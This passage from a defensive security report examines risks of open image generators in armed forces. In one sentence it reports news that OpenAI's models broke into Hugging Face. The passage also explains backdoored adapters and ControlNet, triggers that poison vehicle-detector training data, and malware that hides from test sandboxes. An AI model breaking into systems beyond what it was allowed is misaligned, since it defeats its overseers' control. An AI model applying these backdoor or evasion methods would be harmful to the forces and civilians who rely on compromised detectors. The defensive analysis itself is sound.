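The researchers then checked each adapter against its true subject and one wrong subject, and the program was right 98% of the time. For one adapter of the actor Brad Pitt, the winning prompt contained both "brad" and "pitt". The tests covered people, anime characters and art styles on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Telling one armoured personnel carrier from another might be harder, though a person looking at the generated pictures could probably do it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* recovers training subjects from the weights without generating pictures or using a graphics card.

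### What the image file carries

Unlike extraction, reading an image file's metadata takes almost no skill. As of 2025, ComfyUI's standard node for saving images wrote the whole workflow into each PNG file as text by default. Anyone who drags such a file into ComfyUI can open the workflow, including the prompt, the random seed, the names of the checkpoint and adapters, the strength of each adapter, the name of any input photograph and any notes the user left in the workflow.

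Automatic1111, another popular interface, also saves its settings by default. Its text is shorter and lists the prompt, seed, sampler, image size, and the checkpoint's name and short digital fingerprint. Diffusers leaves saving to the programmer and does not record the prompt automatically.

Suppose a unit makes a picture of an ordinary truck in the snow for a training slide and sends the original file to a contractor. The metadata lists an adapter called "boxer_depot_north_v2" and an input photograph with a date in its file name. Neither is visible in the picture, and the person who approved its release may not have known to check the metadata. The fingerprint of a private checkpoint would also link every picture made with that checkpoint, even though it would match no public file.

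Large social networks usually strip this text when somebody uploads a picture. E-mail attachments and shared folders leave it in place.

### Tracing a picture to its generator

A picture without metadata may still contain signs of its origin, such as a deliberately added watermark. The original Stable Diffusion program hid a short text watermark in the pixels of each picture, but users could remove this step by deleting a line of code.

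In 2023 researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria built a watermark into the model itself by retraining its decoder so that every output carried a hidden 48-bit string. They reported recognising over 90% of pictures even after cropping away nine-tenths of the image, with fewer than one false match in a million.

Such a mark survives some damage because the detector tolerates wrong bits. An unmarked picture agrees with each bit half the time by chance, so if the detector accepts up to 7 errors in 48 bits, the probability of a false match is

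$$\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{48}{k}\approx 3\times10^{-7}.$$

If compression and resizing flip each bit with a probability of 10%, the detector still recognises about 90% of marked pictures, but at 20% it recognises only about 23%. A watermark that works well on the original file can therefore fail on a copy that several people have forwarded and shrunk. Users who run the model themselves can remove the watermark even more easily, by loading an unmarked copy of the decoder.

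Statistical traces are an accidental result of the decoder building a large picture from a small latent. They are faint, regular patterns that a program can detect after subtracting the visible content. Researchers at the University of Naples Federico II found them in several diffusion models in 2022. Compression and resizing, which social networks apply, weaken the patterns. Most adapters leave the decoder unchanged, so the patterns should survive fine-tuning, but they would normally identify only a model family with thousands of users.

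Meier concludes that using generated pictures helps the sender because they are significantly harder to attribute. Influence campaigns used to recycle old photographs, and investigators could find the originals by reverse image search, which looks for the same picture elsewhere on the web. A newly generated picture has no original to find. Generated text likewise removes the language mistakes that once gave foreign authors away.

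Most generated pictures are hard to trace to a source, but memorised ones are an exception. Sharma and Martiniani used reverse image search to find the web sources of memorised pictures of rooms. Partly synthetic pictures are also easier to trace. When Mathys and colleagues painted tanks into real photographs of Kharkiv, most of each photograph was unchanged, so a search could lead to the original and expose the addition. Once a fake is circulating, a search can also find earlier copies and perhaps the account that first posted it.

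Meier argues that defenders' cyber units should detect, monitor and catalogue the peculiarities each model leaves in its pictures. Such a catalogue could at least link several pictures to the same campaign. It would also help opponents link the pictures of an army that uses them to deceive, particularly if the army makes them all with the same unusual model or its own adapter.

### Who learns what from hosted and self-run models

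With a hosted service, the provider is the first to learn what an army is doing, because it receives every prompt and uploaded picture, along with the account and the time. Deleting a conversation from the screen may not delete the provider's copy. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order did not cover business customers on certain contracts, and the court lifted it that autumn.

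Providers also expose data by mistake. In early 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found a publicly accessible database belonging to the South Korean image service GenNomis. It held more than 90,000 files, including generated pictures and some of the prompts.

| Information | Hosted service | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The provider receives all of them | They stay on the machine but may leave inside image files |
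| Training photographs | The customer uploads them | They stay on the machine, but an adapter may reproduce some |
| Subjects of interest | The provider sees them in prompts and uploads | Anyone who obtains the adapters can work them out |
| Origin of a picture | The provider may be able to match it to an account | Traces lead to a model, and metadata may lead further |

The leaks from a self-run model are smaller and mostly under the user's control, except when malware steals files. If the adapters never leave a well-guarded network, nobody outside can run FineXtract on them. A unit that posts an adapter on a sharing site, or gives it to an ally or contractor, permanently loses that protection. A hosted provider already has the photographs used for fine-tuning, but if it keeps the model on its own servers and returns only pictures, other customers will find these attacks harder, because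 most such attacks require the weights or the denoiser's noise estimates.

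## How a compromised image model could harm military operations

A stolen adapter can show an enemy which vehicles an army is interested in. A malicious extension or a tampered adapter could do more harm by giving an enemy a way into military systems or weakening software that soldiers rely on. Armies download the same files as hobbyists but have more capable opponents. The ComfyUI attackers mostly took whatever computers they could reach, while an intelligence service can pick one unit, find out which tools its staff prefer, and spend months preparing malicious files for them to install.

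An army also has more to lose than a hobbyist, because a military computer may connect to mail, personnel or logistics systems. A hobbyist who gets a strange picture deletes it, but an army may feed thousands of generated pictures into a vehicle-detection program without anyone looking at them closely. Some staff will install a useful tool without asking, so the security office won't know to check its files.

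Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (*Mind the Gap*, 2024) argue that commercial foundation models, including image generators such as DALL-E, give enemies more ways to attack any military system that uses them, mainly because nobody can trace how such a model was developed. Makers of safety-critical military equipment have to document every part and every step of its development. Developers of commercial models use huge collections of web data and employ many people to label pictures or rate answers, any of whom could plant a backdoor. The US Navy's chief information officer, whom they quote, called commercial models "not recommended for operational use cases". They conclude that armed forces may have to keep military AI completely separate from commercial models.

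That standard makes sense for a program that helps choose targets, but it seems excessive for a recruitment poster. The AI Now Institute, where two of the three authors work, warns that even routine uses such as communications and IT support can endanger defence infrastructure. The risk from generating a poster depends mostly on what else the computer used to make it can access.

### Attacks on open AI tools and on defence users

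Attackers do target the shared parts of open AI software. On 30 April 2026, users of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training neural networks, alerted its maintainers that two versions on Python's public package site were compromised, according to Last Week in AI (2026). The library has more than three million downloads a month. The attackers had gone after the packages that people install and left the source code alone, so a review of the source code would have found nothing. (The original Stable Diffusion program also uses Lightning, but a much older version.)

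Attackers also target companies that run open models for customers. In November 2026 one such company, Fireworks, reported that attackers had accessed some customers' model weights and datasets, according to InternetUA's *Три атаки на платформи ШІ* (2026). An army that had rented such a service to train an adapter could have both the adapter and the training photographs stolen.

Some attackers behave like real developers, publishing useful packages and regular releases to win trust for malicious code, according to Rick Anthony of Amazon's cloud division in Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026). Some of that code runs only when a user's prompt contains a typing error, so a tester would rarely trigger it. Amazon's chief security officer was "really concerned" about China and Russia, which face no penalty for practising on real targets.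 Amazon sells tools for finding such code, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

Separate evidence suggests that state hackers single out defence companies. Phillips, in *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies*, reports that a group linked to North Korea stole sensitive data from a Californian defence company that was developing AI. In November 2026 Google described an intrusion in the US aerospace sector where attackers used an AI hacking tool (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). Neither incident is known to have involved an image model.

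### From a press office to other systems

Suppose a sergeant in a press office installs a ComfyUI extension that steals passwords, as NullBulge's did. The theft would harm the rest of the force only if every condition in this table holds.

| What the attacker needs | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Somebody installs the extension | The unit allows only reviewed software, and the review finds the malicious code |
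| The code can read files and passwords | ComfyUI runs on a separate machine that holds nothing else |
| The code can send data out | The computer has no outside connection, or a firewall blocks unknown addresses |
| The computer holds useful logins | Staff never use it for work accounts |
| The stolen logins still work | The system also requires a smart card, or the login has expired |
| The account opens something valuable | It opens only the press office's own files |

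The first condition depends partly on how long approval takes. Manually checking compiled software for malicious code can take weeks per file, according to the U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (2026), which describes a tool meant to find likely risks in minutes. Extensions are usually readable Python, so they may be quicker to check. But someone who wants a dozen extensions and expects a long wait may well use a home computer instead.

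Defence staff have already had logins stolen, though not through an image tool. Infostealers are programs that copy saved passwords and login cookies and send them to a criminal. The security company Hudson Rock found them on computers belonging to employees of Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Honeywell. It also found stolen logins of US Army and Navy personnel, including some for email and remote access (Gal (2025), in *Infostealing Malware Infections in the U.S. Military & Defense Sector*). According to SC Media, the victims had typically downloaded a file such as a game modification or an infected PDF.

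One Honeywell employee's infected computer held 56 logins for the company's systems and 45 for other organisations' systems, according to TechRadar's *US military and defense contractors hit with Infostealer malware*. Hudson Rock sells services based on this kind of data, and a stolen login doesn't prove that anyone used it. Still, the Disney breach shows that an image extension can start the same chain of events in place of the game modification.

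Each attempt will probably fail, but an attacker can make many. If each of the six conditions held half the time, independently of the others, one installation would succeed with a probability of

$$0.5^6=\frac{1}{64}\approx1.6\%.$$

With 100 installations in different units, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{64}\right)^{100}\approx79\%.$$

The 50% figure is invented, and the conditions are not really independent, because a unit careless about one is likely to be careless about others.

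Even on a closed network, malicious code could alter generated pictures meant to train a detector. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studies this kind of tampering, in which the attacker adds a hidden pattern to generated pictures of one class but leaves their labels correct.

### From an adapter to a vehicle detector

A backdoored adapter could produce pictures that corrupt a detector's training data, without running any code. An army might use the adapter to generate pictures of vehicles, some containing a mark the attacker chose, and then train a detector on them. If the detector learns to connect the mark with a wrong answer, the enemy could paint the mark on real vehicles to cause the same error. A word in the prompt can trigger the image model to draw the mark, and the mark later triggers the detector's error.

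*BadDet* (2022) describes how a trigger in an image can make a backdoored detector miss an object, give it the wrong type, or report an object that isn't there. Tanks marked with the trigger could surprise an army whose detector missed them. False detections could lead the army to waste ammunition, and a wrong type could lead it to fire on a civilian truck.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested most of this chain with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. The tampered generators needed no trigger word, because they added a hidden pattern whenever they drew one chosen class and drew everything else normally. The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated pictures and tested it on new photographs of other things with the pattern added. An attack succeeded if the classifier assigned such a photograph to the chosen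 class.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the attack succeeded 63% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was slightly higher than when no generated pictures were used, so the victim would have seen an improvement. Lu and colleagues had trained these generators from scratch, which takes a lot of computing power for a large model. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes less but worked less well, because the autoencoder blurs fine patterns and the denoiser tends to remove them as noise. Plain fine-tuning gave a success rate of 2.5% with one pattern. A method designed to preserve the patterns reached 46.5% and 63.7% with two other patterns, and two standard defences did not stop it.

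An army could avoid strangers' adapters by training its own, as the Dutch team did. But that team still relied on outside parts, including the FLUX base model and ControlNet. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) put a backdoor into ControlNet by poisoning its training data. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack worked 64% to 98% of the time. The attack would be hard to use against the Dutch method, because the trigger was a logo in the guiding outline, and the Dutch team made its outlines from 3D models. Anyone looking through vehicle pictures would also notice the hidden output, which was sexual imagery.

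### How many poisoned pictures a detector needs

Suppose an army generates 10,000 pictures from 20 prompt templates, using each equally often, and one template happens to contain the trigger word. If the trigger always works, the number of affected pictures is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{20}=500,$$

or 5% of the set. If the army then adds 10,000 real photographs, the share falls to 2.5%. A trigger that works only 90% of the time brings it down to 2.25%.

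In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the poisoned pictures were equivalent to 5% of the classifier's training set. When Lu and colleagues added the pattern to only half of the chosen class's pictures before training the generator, equivalent to 2.5% of the set, the success rates fell to between 14% and 76%.

The results for detectors vary more. *TransCAB* (2022) attacked one detector with only 20 carefully selected poisoned pictures, but needed more for two others. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, which an image generator could draw more easily than a fine pattern. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) made detectors miss objects or report objects that weren't there, without changing any labels. *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024) tested visible and invisible triggers. The only test with military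 vehicles is in *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from TNO, the organisation behind the synthetic vehicle study.

| Experiment | Detector | Poisoned share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TransCAB* | Faster R-CNN | 0.14% | About 93% |
| *CIS-BA* | YOLOv3 | 0.9% | Levels off above this share |
| Cheng and colleagues | Tested on COCO, everyday photographs | 5% | Over 92% |
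| *Twin Trigger Generative Networks* | YOLOv7 | 20% | Almost 100% |
| Liezenga and colleagues | YOLOv10, military vehicles | 20% | At most 10% |
| Liezenga and colleagues | YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, military vehicles | 30% | At most 39% |
| Liezenga and colleagues | YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, military vehicles | 40% | At most 52% |

Most of these results suggest that 5% would be enough, but the military ones suggest it would be far too little. Liezenga and colleagues tested one kind of attack on a small set of 1,456 pictures, in which they added a coloured patch and changed the labels to "military truck". When the attack succeeded most often, the detector's F1 score on clean pictures, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop its owner would probably notice. The detector also often labelled vehicles without a patch as military trucks, so part of the measured success came from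 general damage rather than the trigger. The researchers doubt that a real attacker could do the trial and error needed to find a good patch size and poisoning rate.

The share matters, but the pictures also have to link the mark to a particular wrong answer. If the mark appears equally often on every type of vehicle, each with its correct label, the training data gives the detector no basis for connecting the mark with any one type. Labelling pictures automatically by adapter, as in the Dutch study, could help the attacker create that link. If a backdoored "tank" adapter drew a marked truck, the picture would go into the training set labelled as a tank.

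Using separate adapters also limits the damage. The Dutch team made 150 pictures with each of 15 adapters and, in its smaller experiment, added 120 real photographs, for a total of 2,370 images. If one adapter had a backdoor and one prompt in 20 contained its trigger, only seven or eight images would be affected, about 0.3%. A backdoor like the one by Lu and colleagues, which needs no trigger word, would affect all 150 of that adapter's pictures, or 6.3%. An attacker would therefore probably prefer that kind, although a mark in every picture of one vehicle is easier to spot. Nobody appears to have tested the whole chain from a backdoored adapter to a military vehicle detector.

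### Forged satellite images

Generated pictures can also mislead an army that has never installed an image model. Meier imagines an attacker who breaks into the supply chain of a commercial satellite company and secretly adds generated pictures to those an opponent buys. The opponent's analysts have no good way to check the pictures. The analysts might report few enemy troops in an area full of them, and commanders might then send in too small a force. Meier expects a series of such errors to cause casualties, internal friction and investigations.

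In this scenario, the enemy causes harm by using an image generator, which could be an open model or one it built itself. Securing ComfyUI or scanning adapters would not prevent this, because the harm doesn't depend on a flaw in the victim's own image software.

Generating fake satellite pictures is becoming feasible. Meier cites researchers who used ControlNet and OpenStreetMap data to generate satellite pictures of Scotland, and a 2025 method called Text2Earth that can generate pictures of any part of the globe and add infrastructure to existing ones. The break-in is probably harder than generating the pictures. The forgeries would also have to agree with earlier pictures of the same place, pictures from other satellites and reports from the ground. An attacker who had broken in could hide a few vehicles with ordinary editing software, so a generator would help most with altering many pictures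 or large areas.

### Models from rival states

Several of the best open-weight image models come from China, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Tencent's HunyuanImage. A developer controls the whole training process, so it could plant a backdoor more easily than someone who uploads an adapter. A government could also order it to do so. Buyers could not rule out a backdoor by testing, because they wouldn't know the trigger. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have planted a backdoor in an image model.

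Official restrictions have mostly targeted language models. In early 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use the Chinese model DeepSeek, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices. The US defence policy law signed that December ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Part of the worry was that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, which a downloaded model on a closed network cannot do. A downloaded model could still contain a backdoor, however, and a rule that covers only the company's app and not its weights would not address that risk.

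Restrictions in 2026 followed national lines less neatly. The US government designated an American company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk. In July, many large technology companies signed a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

The letter came days after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but notes that Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after trying American models. A ban on Chinese models would have ruled this out.

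That case concerned language models and doesn't make Chinese image models safe. But many of the risks depend little on a model's country of origin. Anyone can upload a tampered copy of a German model, and the adapters and extensions added to it may come from anonymous people anywhere. The lack of traceability that Khlaaf and colleagues criticise also applies to American models. An army would have good reason to avoid a rival's base model for a detector that helps choose targets, because a backdoor there could serve that rival directly. The base model's origin matters less for a poster made on an isolated computer.

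### Whether other software is the easier way in

Armed forces do suffer serious breaches, though none is publicly known to have come through an image model. In November 2026, hackers got into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, which could endanger tactical, personnel and logistics data, according to *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026). The breach did not affect mission-critical or classified systems, according to *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (SecurityWeek, 2026).

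The lack of known cases could partly be due to secrecy. An investigator who finds that someone used a stolen password may also never learn that an image-generation tool stole it, and if a detector missed a tank because of a marking on it, the failure would look like an ordinary error.

But attackers also have many other ways to get into a system. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that came to light in October 2026, including some in the programming language PHP and in GitLab, a software development platform. Far more organisations run such software than run ComfyUI. An attacker who only wants passwords will also reach more defence staff with a malicious game modification or PDF than with an image extension. The extension makes more sense against a unit that the attacker knows is using image tools.

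An enemy who wants to hide tanks from a detector also has simpler methods than a backdoor. Even the best detector in the Dutch study made mistakes on a fairly easy test, so netting, mud or distance might be enough to hide a tank. A backdoor would be worth the trouble mainly if the enemy could rely on it to work at a chosen moment, but in the one test with military vehicles it worked at best about half the time.

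## Ways to reduce the risk and what each leaves open

Most of these attacks work only if somebody loads a file or installs an extension, so an army has several chances to stop them between the download and the finished picture. The fullest official advice is NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of guidance that Australia's cyber agency wrote with seven partners, including the US National Security Agency. The guidance covers all kinds of AI, so an organisation has to work out how it applies to image generators.

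### Choosing a source and checking the file

A unit can avoid many malicious files by downloading a model from the developer's own page instead of a stranger's copy. The agencies call this simple and effective, but also advise treating everything from the web as untrusted. This precaution doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the developer's account, or if the developer planted a backdoor. It is also hard to apply to adapters, which often come from hobbyists with no reputation to check. Adapters are a large part of what people share. Liu and Zhang cite a June 2026 Hugging Face count in which more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints were LoRA-based.

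The next check is whether the file is the one its author published. A checksum, or hash, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in a checkpoint gives a completely different hash, so a user who compares the download's hash with the published one will notice a damaged or swapped file. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published hash.

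A digital signature makes that harder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign a whole model release. The publisher's program computes a hash $H$ for each of the $n$ files and puts the results in a list:

$$M=\big(H(f_1),H(f_2),\dots,H(f_n)\big)$$

The publisher then signs the list of file hashes, $M$, with a private key $k$ that only the publisher should have, producing $s=\mathrm{Sign}_k(M)$. The user's program recomputes the hashes and checks $s$ with the matching public key. An attacker who changes a file would also have to change the list, and cannot sign the new list without the private key. The check also catches an extra Python file in the folder if the program rejects files that are not on the list.

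A valid signature confirms who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show that the model behaves safely. If a developer plants a backdoor and then signs the release, the signature will still be valid. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign a malicious file.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Nvidia's and Google's model-sharing sites have adopted the standard. This does little for someone who downloads a hobbyist's adapter from another site, and that person would also need to know whose key to trust. An army could make better use of signatures internally, because the standard works with an organisation's own keys. Its security office could sign every file it approves and set the army's computers to refuse the rest.

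### Converting and scanning model files

If a model comes only as a pickle file, the army can convert it to safetensors with a program that loads the file and copies the arrays of numbers into a new file. Loading the pickle file can run any code hidden in it, so the conversion should take place on an isolated machine that the operator wipes afterwards. The new file has a different hash, so the original signature no longer matches and the security office has to sign the new file.

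Converting a model to safetensors removes pickle instructions but copies the weights exactly, including any backdoor. The agencies also warn that attackers can hide pieces of malware in the weights. Safetensors cannot run these pieces, but a malicious extension could collect and run them. Compressing the model or training it further may break them up, but often reduces the model's quality.

Scanning can catch known kinds of attack in a file that has passed the earlier checks. Pickle scanners miss some malicious files and flag many harmless ones. TokenScanner, the best published scanner for backdoored adapters, wrongly flags about a tenth of clean adapters. The agencies say it is hard to verify how well such tools work and advise users to assess them before relying on them. A security office could test a scanner with harmless files, such as one that only prints a message when it loads. It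 should also treat a file as having failed if its scan doesn't finish.

### Reviewing extensions and keeping a list

An extension needs a different check because it is supposed to contain code. A reviewer reads the Python and looks for places where it runs system commands, contacts other computers or treats text as code. The reviewer also has to check the installation script and every package the extension downloads, since any of them could contain an attack.

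Reading the code works best against crude malware, and honest mistakes are harder to spot. In 2024 Snyk found one in the picture-upload function of ComfyUI-Impact-Pack, a widely used extension. The function saved each file under whatever name the sender gave it. An attacker could put "../", which means "go up one folder", in the name and so place a Python file among ComfyUI's extensions, where it would run at the next restart. A reviewer looking for hostile code would have found only an ordinary upload function. The developers removed the function because nothing used it any more. Deleting functions that a unit doesn't need is a simple precaution for any extension.

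Once a component passes its checks, the organisation adds it to an approved list, and staff install nothing else. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of specific versions and checking again before each update.

A list of approved extensions can still include unsafe ones if reviewers miss them. Someone has to approve each addition to ComfyUI-Manager's public list, but the maintainers moved two extensions off the default list and marked them unsafe only after Snyk showed that they let a workflow run code.

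A second list, often called a software bill of materials, records what each approved system contains. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary minimum for what these lists should include for AI systems. It covers each model's producer, version, hash and licence, the earlier model it came from and the software it depends on. With such a list, a security office that reads about a flaw in ComfyUI-Easy-Use can find every affected machine in minutes. But the list cannot show what a component's author left out. The G7 document calls such a list "not sufficient" on its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, and recommends connecting it to tools that track known flaws.

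### Running the software in a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment, such as a virtual machine, where a program can access only what its operator allows. An image generator needs to read the approved models, write to one output folder and use the graphics card. It doesn't need an internet connection, e-mail or saved passwords.

Running the model in a sandbox without a network connection protects against attacks that every earlier check has missed, because malicious code cannot open a reverse shell or send passwords to an attacker. The code can still delete the models, alter the pictures or damage anything else in the sandbox. It could also hide a small amount of stolen data in the pixels of a picture that the unit later publishes.

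The operator has to set up the sandbox properly. When Snyk's researchers broke into a hosted ComfyUI container, they found cloud keys in its settings. A container with administrator rights over its host also offers little protection. The sandbox must still give the program access to the graphics card's driver, and the agencies warn that AI accelerators add openings for attack through their drivers and firmware.

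A security office may also test a new extension in a sandbox for a few days, but attackers expect this. The cryptomining malware that Censys found in 2026 was updated to check for signs of a test machine, such as very little memory, a tiny disk or a user name like "sandbox". It quits if it finds enough of them, so the tester would see nothing wrong. Making the test machine look like an ordinary workstation would help, but running the generator in a sandbox permanently is safer, because malware that quits there does no damage.

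### Checking pictures before they leave

A program can remove an image's metadata, including the prompt, workflow and adapter names, in one step by copying only the pixels into a new file. ComfyUI also has a start-up option that stops it from writing this metadata. The user still has to choose a neutral file name, and neither measure helps if the model has reproduced a restricted photograph in the image.

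The army should keep the original file on its own network, because it may later need to prove how it made a picture. Originals of real photographs are useful too. Meier describes an Israeli journalist who enlarged low-resolution photographs of Hamas leaders with a tool that probably used AI. The results looked synthetic, and commentators accused the journalist of sharing fakes.

Finally, a person checks the picture for faults such as what Meier calls concept fusion, where separate people or pieces of clothing merge into one. In a small sample, this fault was more common with fine-tuned models, the kind an army would use to draw its own equipment. A program can help detect leaks by comparing each picture with the restricted photographs used in training, which is easier for the army than for an outsider because the army has those photographs.

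Checking a sample is a poor substitute for looking at everything. Suppose an army makes 2,250 training pictures for a vehicle detector, as the Dutch team did, and a backdoor has put a visible mark in 8 of them. If a reviewer looks at 200 at random, the chance that at least one marked picture is among them is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{200}{2250}\right)^8\approx53\%.$$

Raising it to 95% takes about 700 pictures. At five seconds each, one person could look through all 2,250 in a little over three hours, which is reasonable for a detector that soldiers will rely on. The reviewer would still miss a pattern too faint to see.

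The table shows how much each safeguard helps against the main attacks. Leakage here includes theft by malware and information that leaves with a picture.

| Safeguard | Malicious file | Malicious extension | Backdoored weights | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted source | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely | Little effect |
| Checksum and signature | Stops swapped files | Stops swapped files | Stops later tampering only | No |
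| Conversion to safetensors | Removes pickle code | No | No | No |
| Scanning | Catches some | Catches known malware | Catches some adapters | No |
| Code review | Finds code beside the weights | Catches obvious attacks | No | May find code that sends data out |
| Approved list | Keeps out unchecked files | Keeps out unchecked code | Keeps out unchecked models | No |
| Sandbox without network | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No | Blocks theft over the network |
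| Metadata removal | No | No | No | Removes prompts and settings |
| Human review | No | No | Catches visible changes | May catch copied photographs |

Protection is weakest against backdoored weights, so an army that needs a detector for targeting has good reason to train its own adapters on photographs it has checked.

### Separating systems and what that costs

Compartmentalisation, Meier's main technical recommendation, extends the idea of a sandbox to whole networks. An army might use a connected computer only for downloads, an isolated one for checks and conversion, and a closed network for making pictures. A separate release desk would remove metadata and pass finished pictures to the press office. Each part would have its own accounts, so a password stolen from the download computer wouldn't open the closed network. The agencies recommend keeping outside data on dedicated isolated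 systems until it passes basic checks, and managing AI hardware through a separate network with its own logins.

Updates arrive more slowly under this arrangement. The fix for ComfyUI-Easy-Use came out on 14 November 2026. A unit that carries in updates on the first of each month would have received it on 1 December at the earliest, or on 1 January if the review took three weeks. Until then, the unit could remove the extension or restrict who can reach the server.

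Carrying files by hand creates its own risk. In 2008 an infected flash drive introduced malware into classified and unclassified US military networks, as the deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, disclosed in 2010. A closed network therefore needs rules about who may bring in a drive, and a computer that checks the drive first.

Users also lose some of the community tools that made open models attractive. Many extensions download extra packages or models during installation, which fails on a closed network unless somebody has copied everything in beforehand. Each extension adds to the review work, so a security office will probably approve a few dozen at most of the more than 1,300 that Snyk counted in 2024. If the approved set were too small, some staff would go back to using their home computers.

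Armed forces could reduce the work of checking models by sharing it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders US defence and intelligence agencies to start joint exchanges of AI models and data, accessible from several separate networks. One office could then check each model once for all users, but any mistake it made could affect all of them, which would make the exchange an attractive target.

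### Content rules an army sets for itself

An army that drops a provider's filter still needs rules about what its staff may generate, though these rules can differ from a public provider's. If it runs its own filter, it can relax the limit on gore for first-aid instructors and keep it for everyone else.

Other limits should apply to everyone, such as bans on sexual images of colleagues and on any sexual image of a child. Even ordinary work needs an output check, because Qu and colleagues measured one unsafe picture in 200 with ordinary captions. At that rate, a batch of 2,000 would contain about 10 unsafe pictures, and a filter that catches 78% of them would leave about 2 for the human reviewer.

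Some limits on armed forces have no equivalent in a public provider's rules. The laws of war allow an army to mislead its enemy with dummy tanks or false pictures, but they prohibit perfidy, which includes killing or wounding an enemy by pretending to surrender or to be a civilian. A classifier can't determine from a picture of a white flag whether it will be used in a training manual or an ambush. An officer who knows the plan has to decide whether the use is lawful, with a lawyer's advice.

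Logs make such rules enforceable. For each picture, the system can record the user, the prompt, the random seed, the settings and the hashes of the checkpoint and adapters, which is usually enough for an investigator to recreate the picture. If several users get the same odd result, the words their prompts have in common may reveal a trigger. The agencies recommend monitoring inputs and outputs partly for this reason. But a complete log of prompts could reveal where a force plans to operate, so it needs at least as much protection as the pictures.

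Somebody also has to be responsible for the filter's settings and for each picture released. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy when their staff use AI. Meier found in March 2025 that NATO and the US Defense Department were studying generative AI but that nobody had published clear rules of engagement for its military use. Until such rules exist, a unit can at least name one person who may relax a filter and another who approves pictures for release.

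American policy shows that a force can reject a vendor's limits and still want some of its own. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy, signed by the Secretary, that demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*). The next month OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified network. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. He also said that the company would build technical safeguards and that the department wanted them too.

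### Official guidance and law in late 2026

The international advice is recent and mostly voluntary. The current version of the Australian-led guidance dates from 6 March 2026, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), and the G7 list followed in May. In July the US agency CISA and partners from many countries updated the general standard for listing software components, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). An army that runs ComfyUI needs both kinds of list, one for the models and one for ordinary software.

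US defence law is more demanding. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the law, which Congress passed in December 2025. The law requires a security policy for all AI in the defence department, covering dangers such as data poisoning and unauthorised access. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* says the policy was due within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. The law also sets up a team to assess AI models and a task force to write standard requirements for AI sandboxes.

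Another provision, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders security rules for the AI that the department acquires. It covers model weights, source code and training data, and the risks it lists include poisoned data and tampering. The department must pass the resulting requirements on to contractors that develop, store or run its AI. But someone who publishes a free adapter anonymously has no contract, so when a soldier downloads that file, nobody outside the department has to meet these requirements, which leaves all the checking to the department.

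The same law limits where models can come from. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ban on DeepSeek's AI extends to AI from countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That appears to cover Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Tencent's HunyuanImage, even on a closed network. The Secretary can grant exceptions case by case, for example for research or counterintelligence. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), US Cyber Command is preparing for such cases with infrastructure that could run even an open-source model from China if its operators wanted one.

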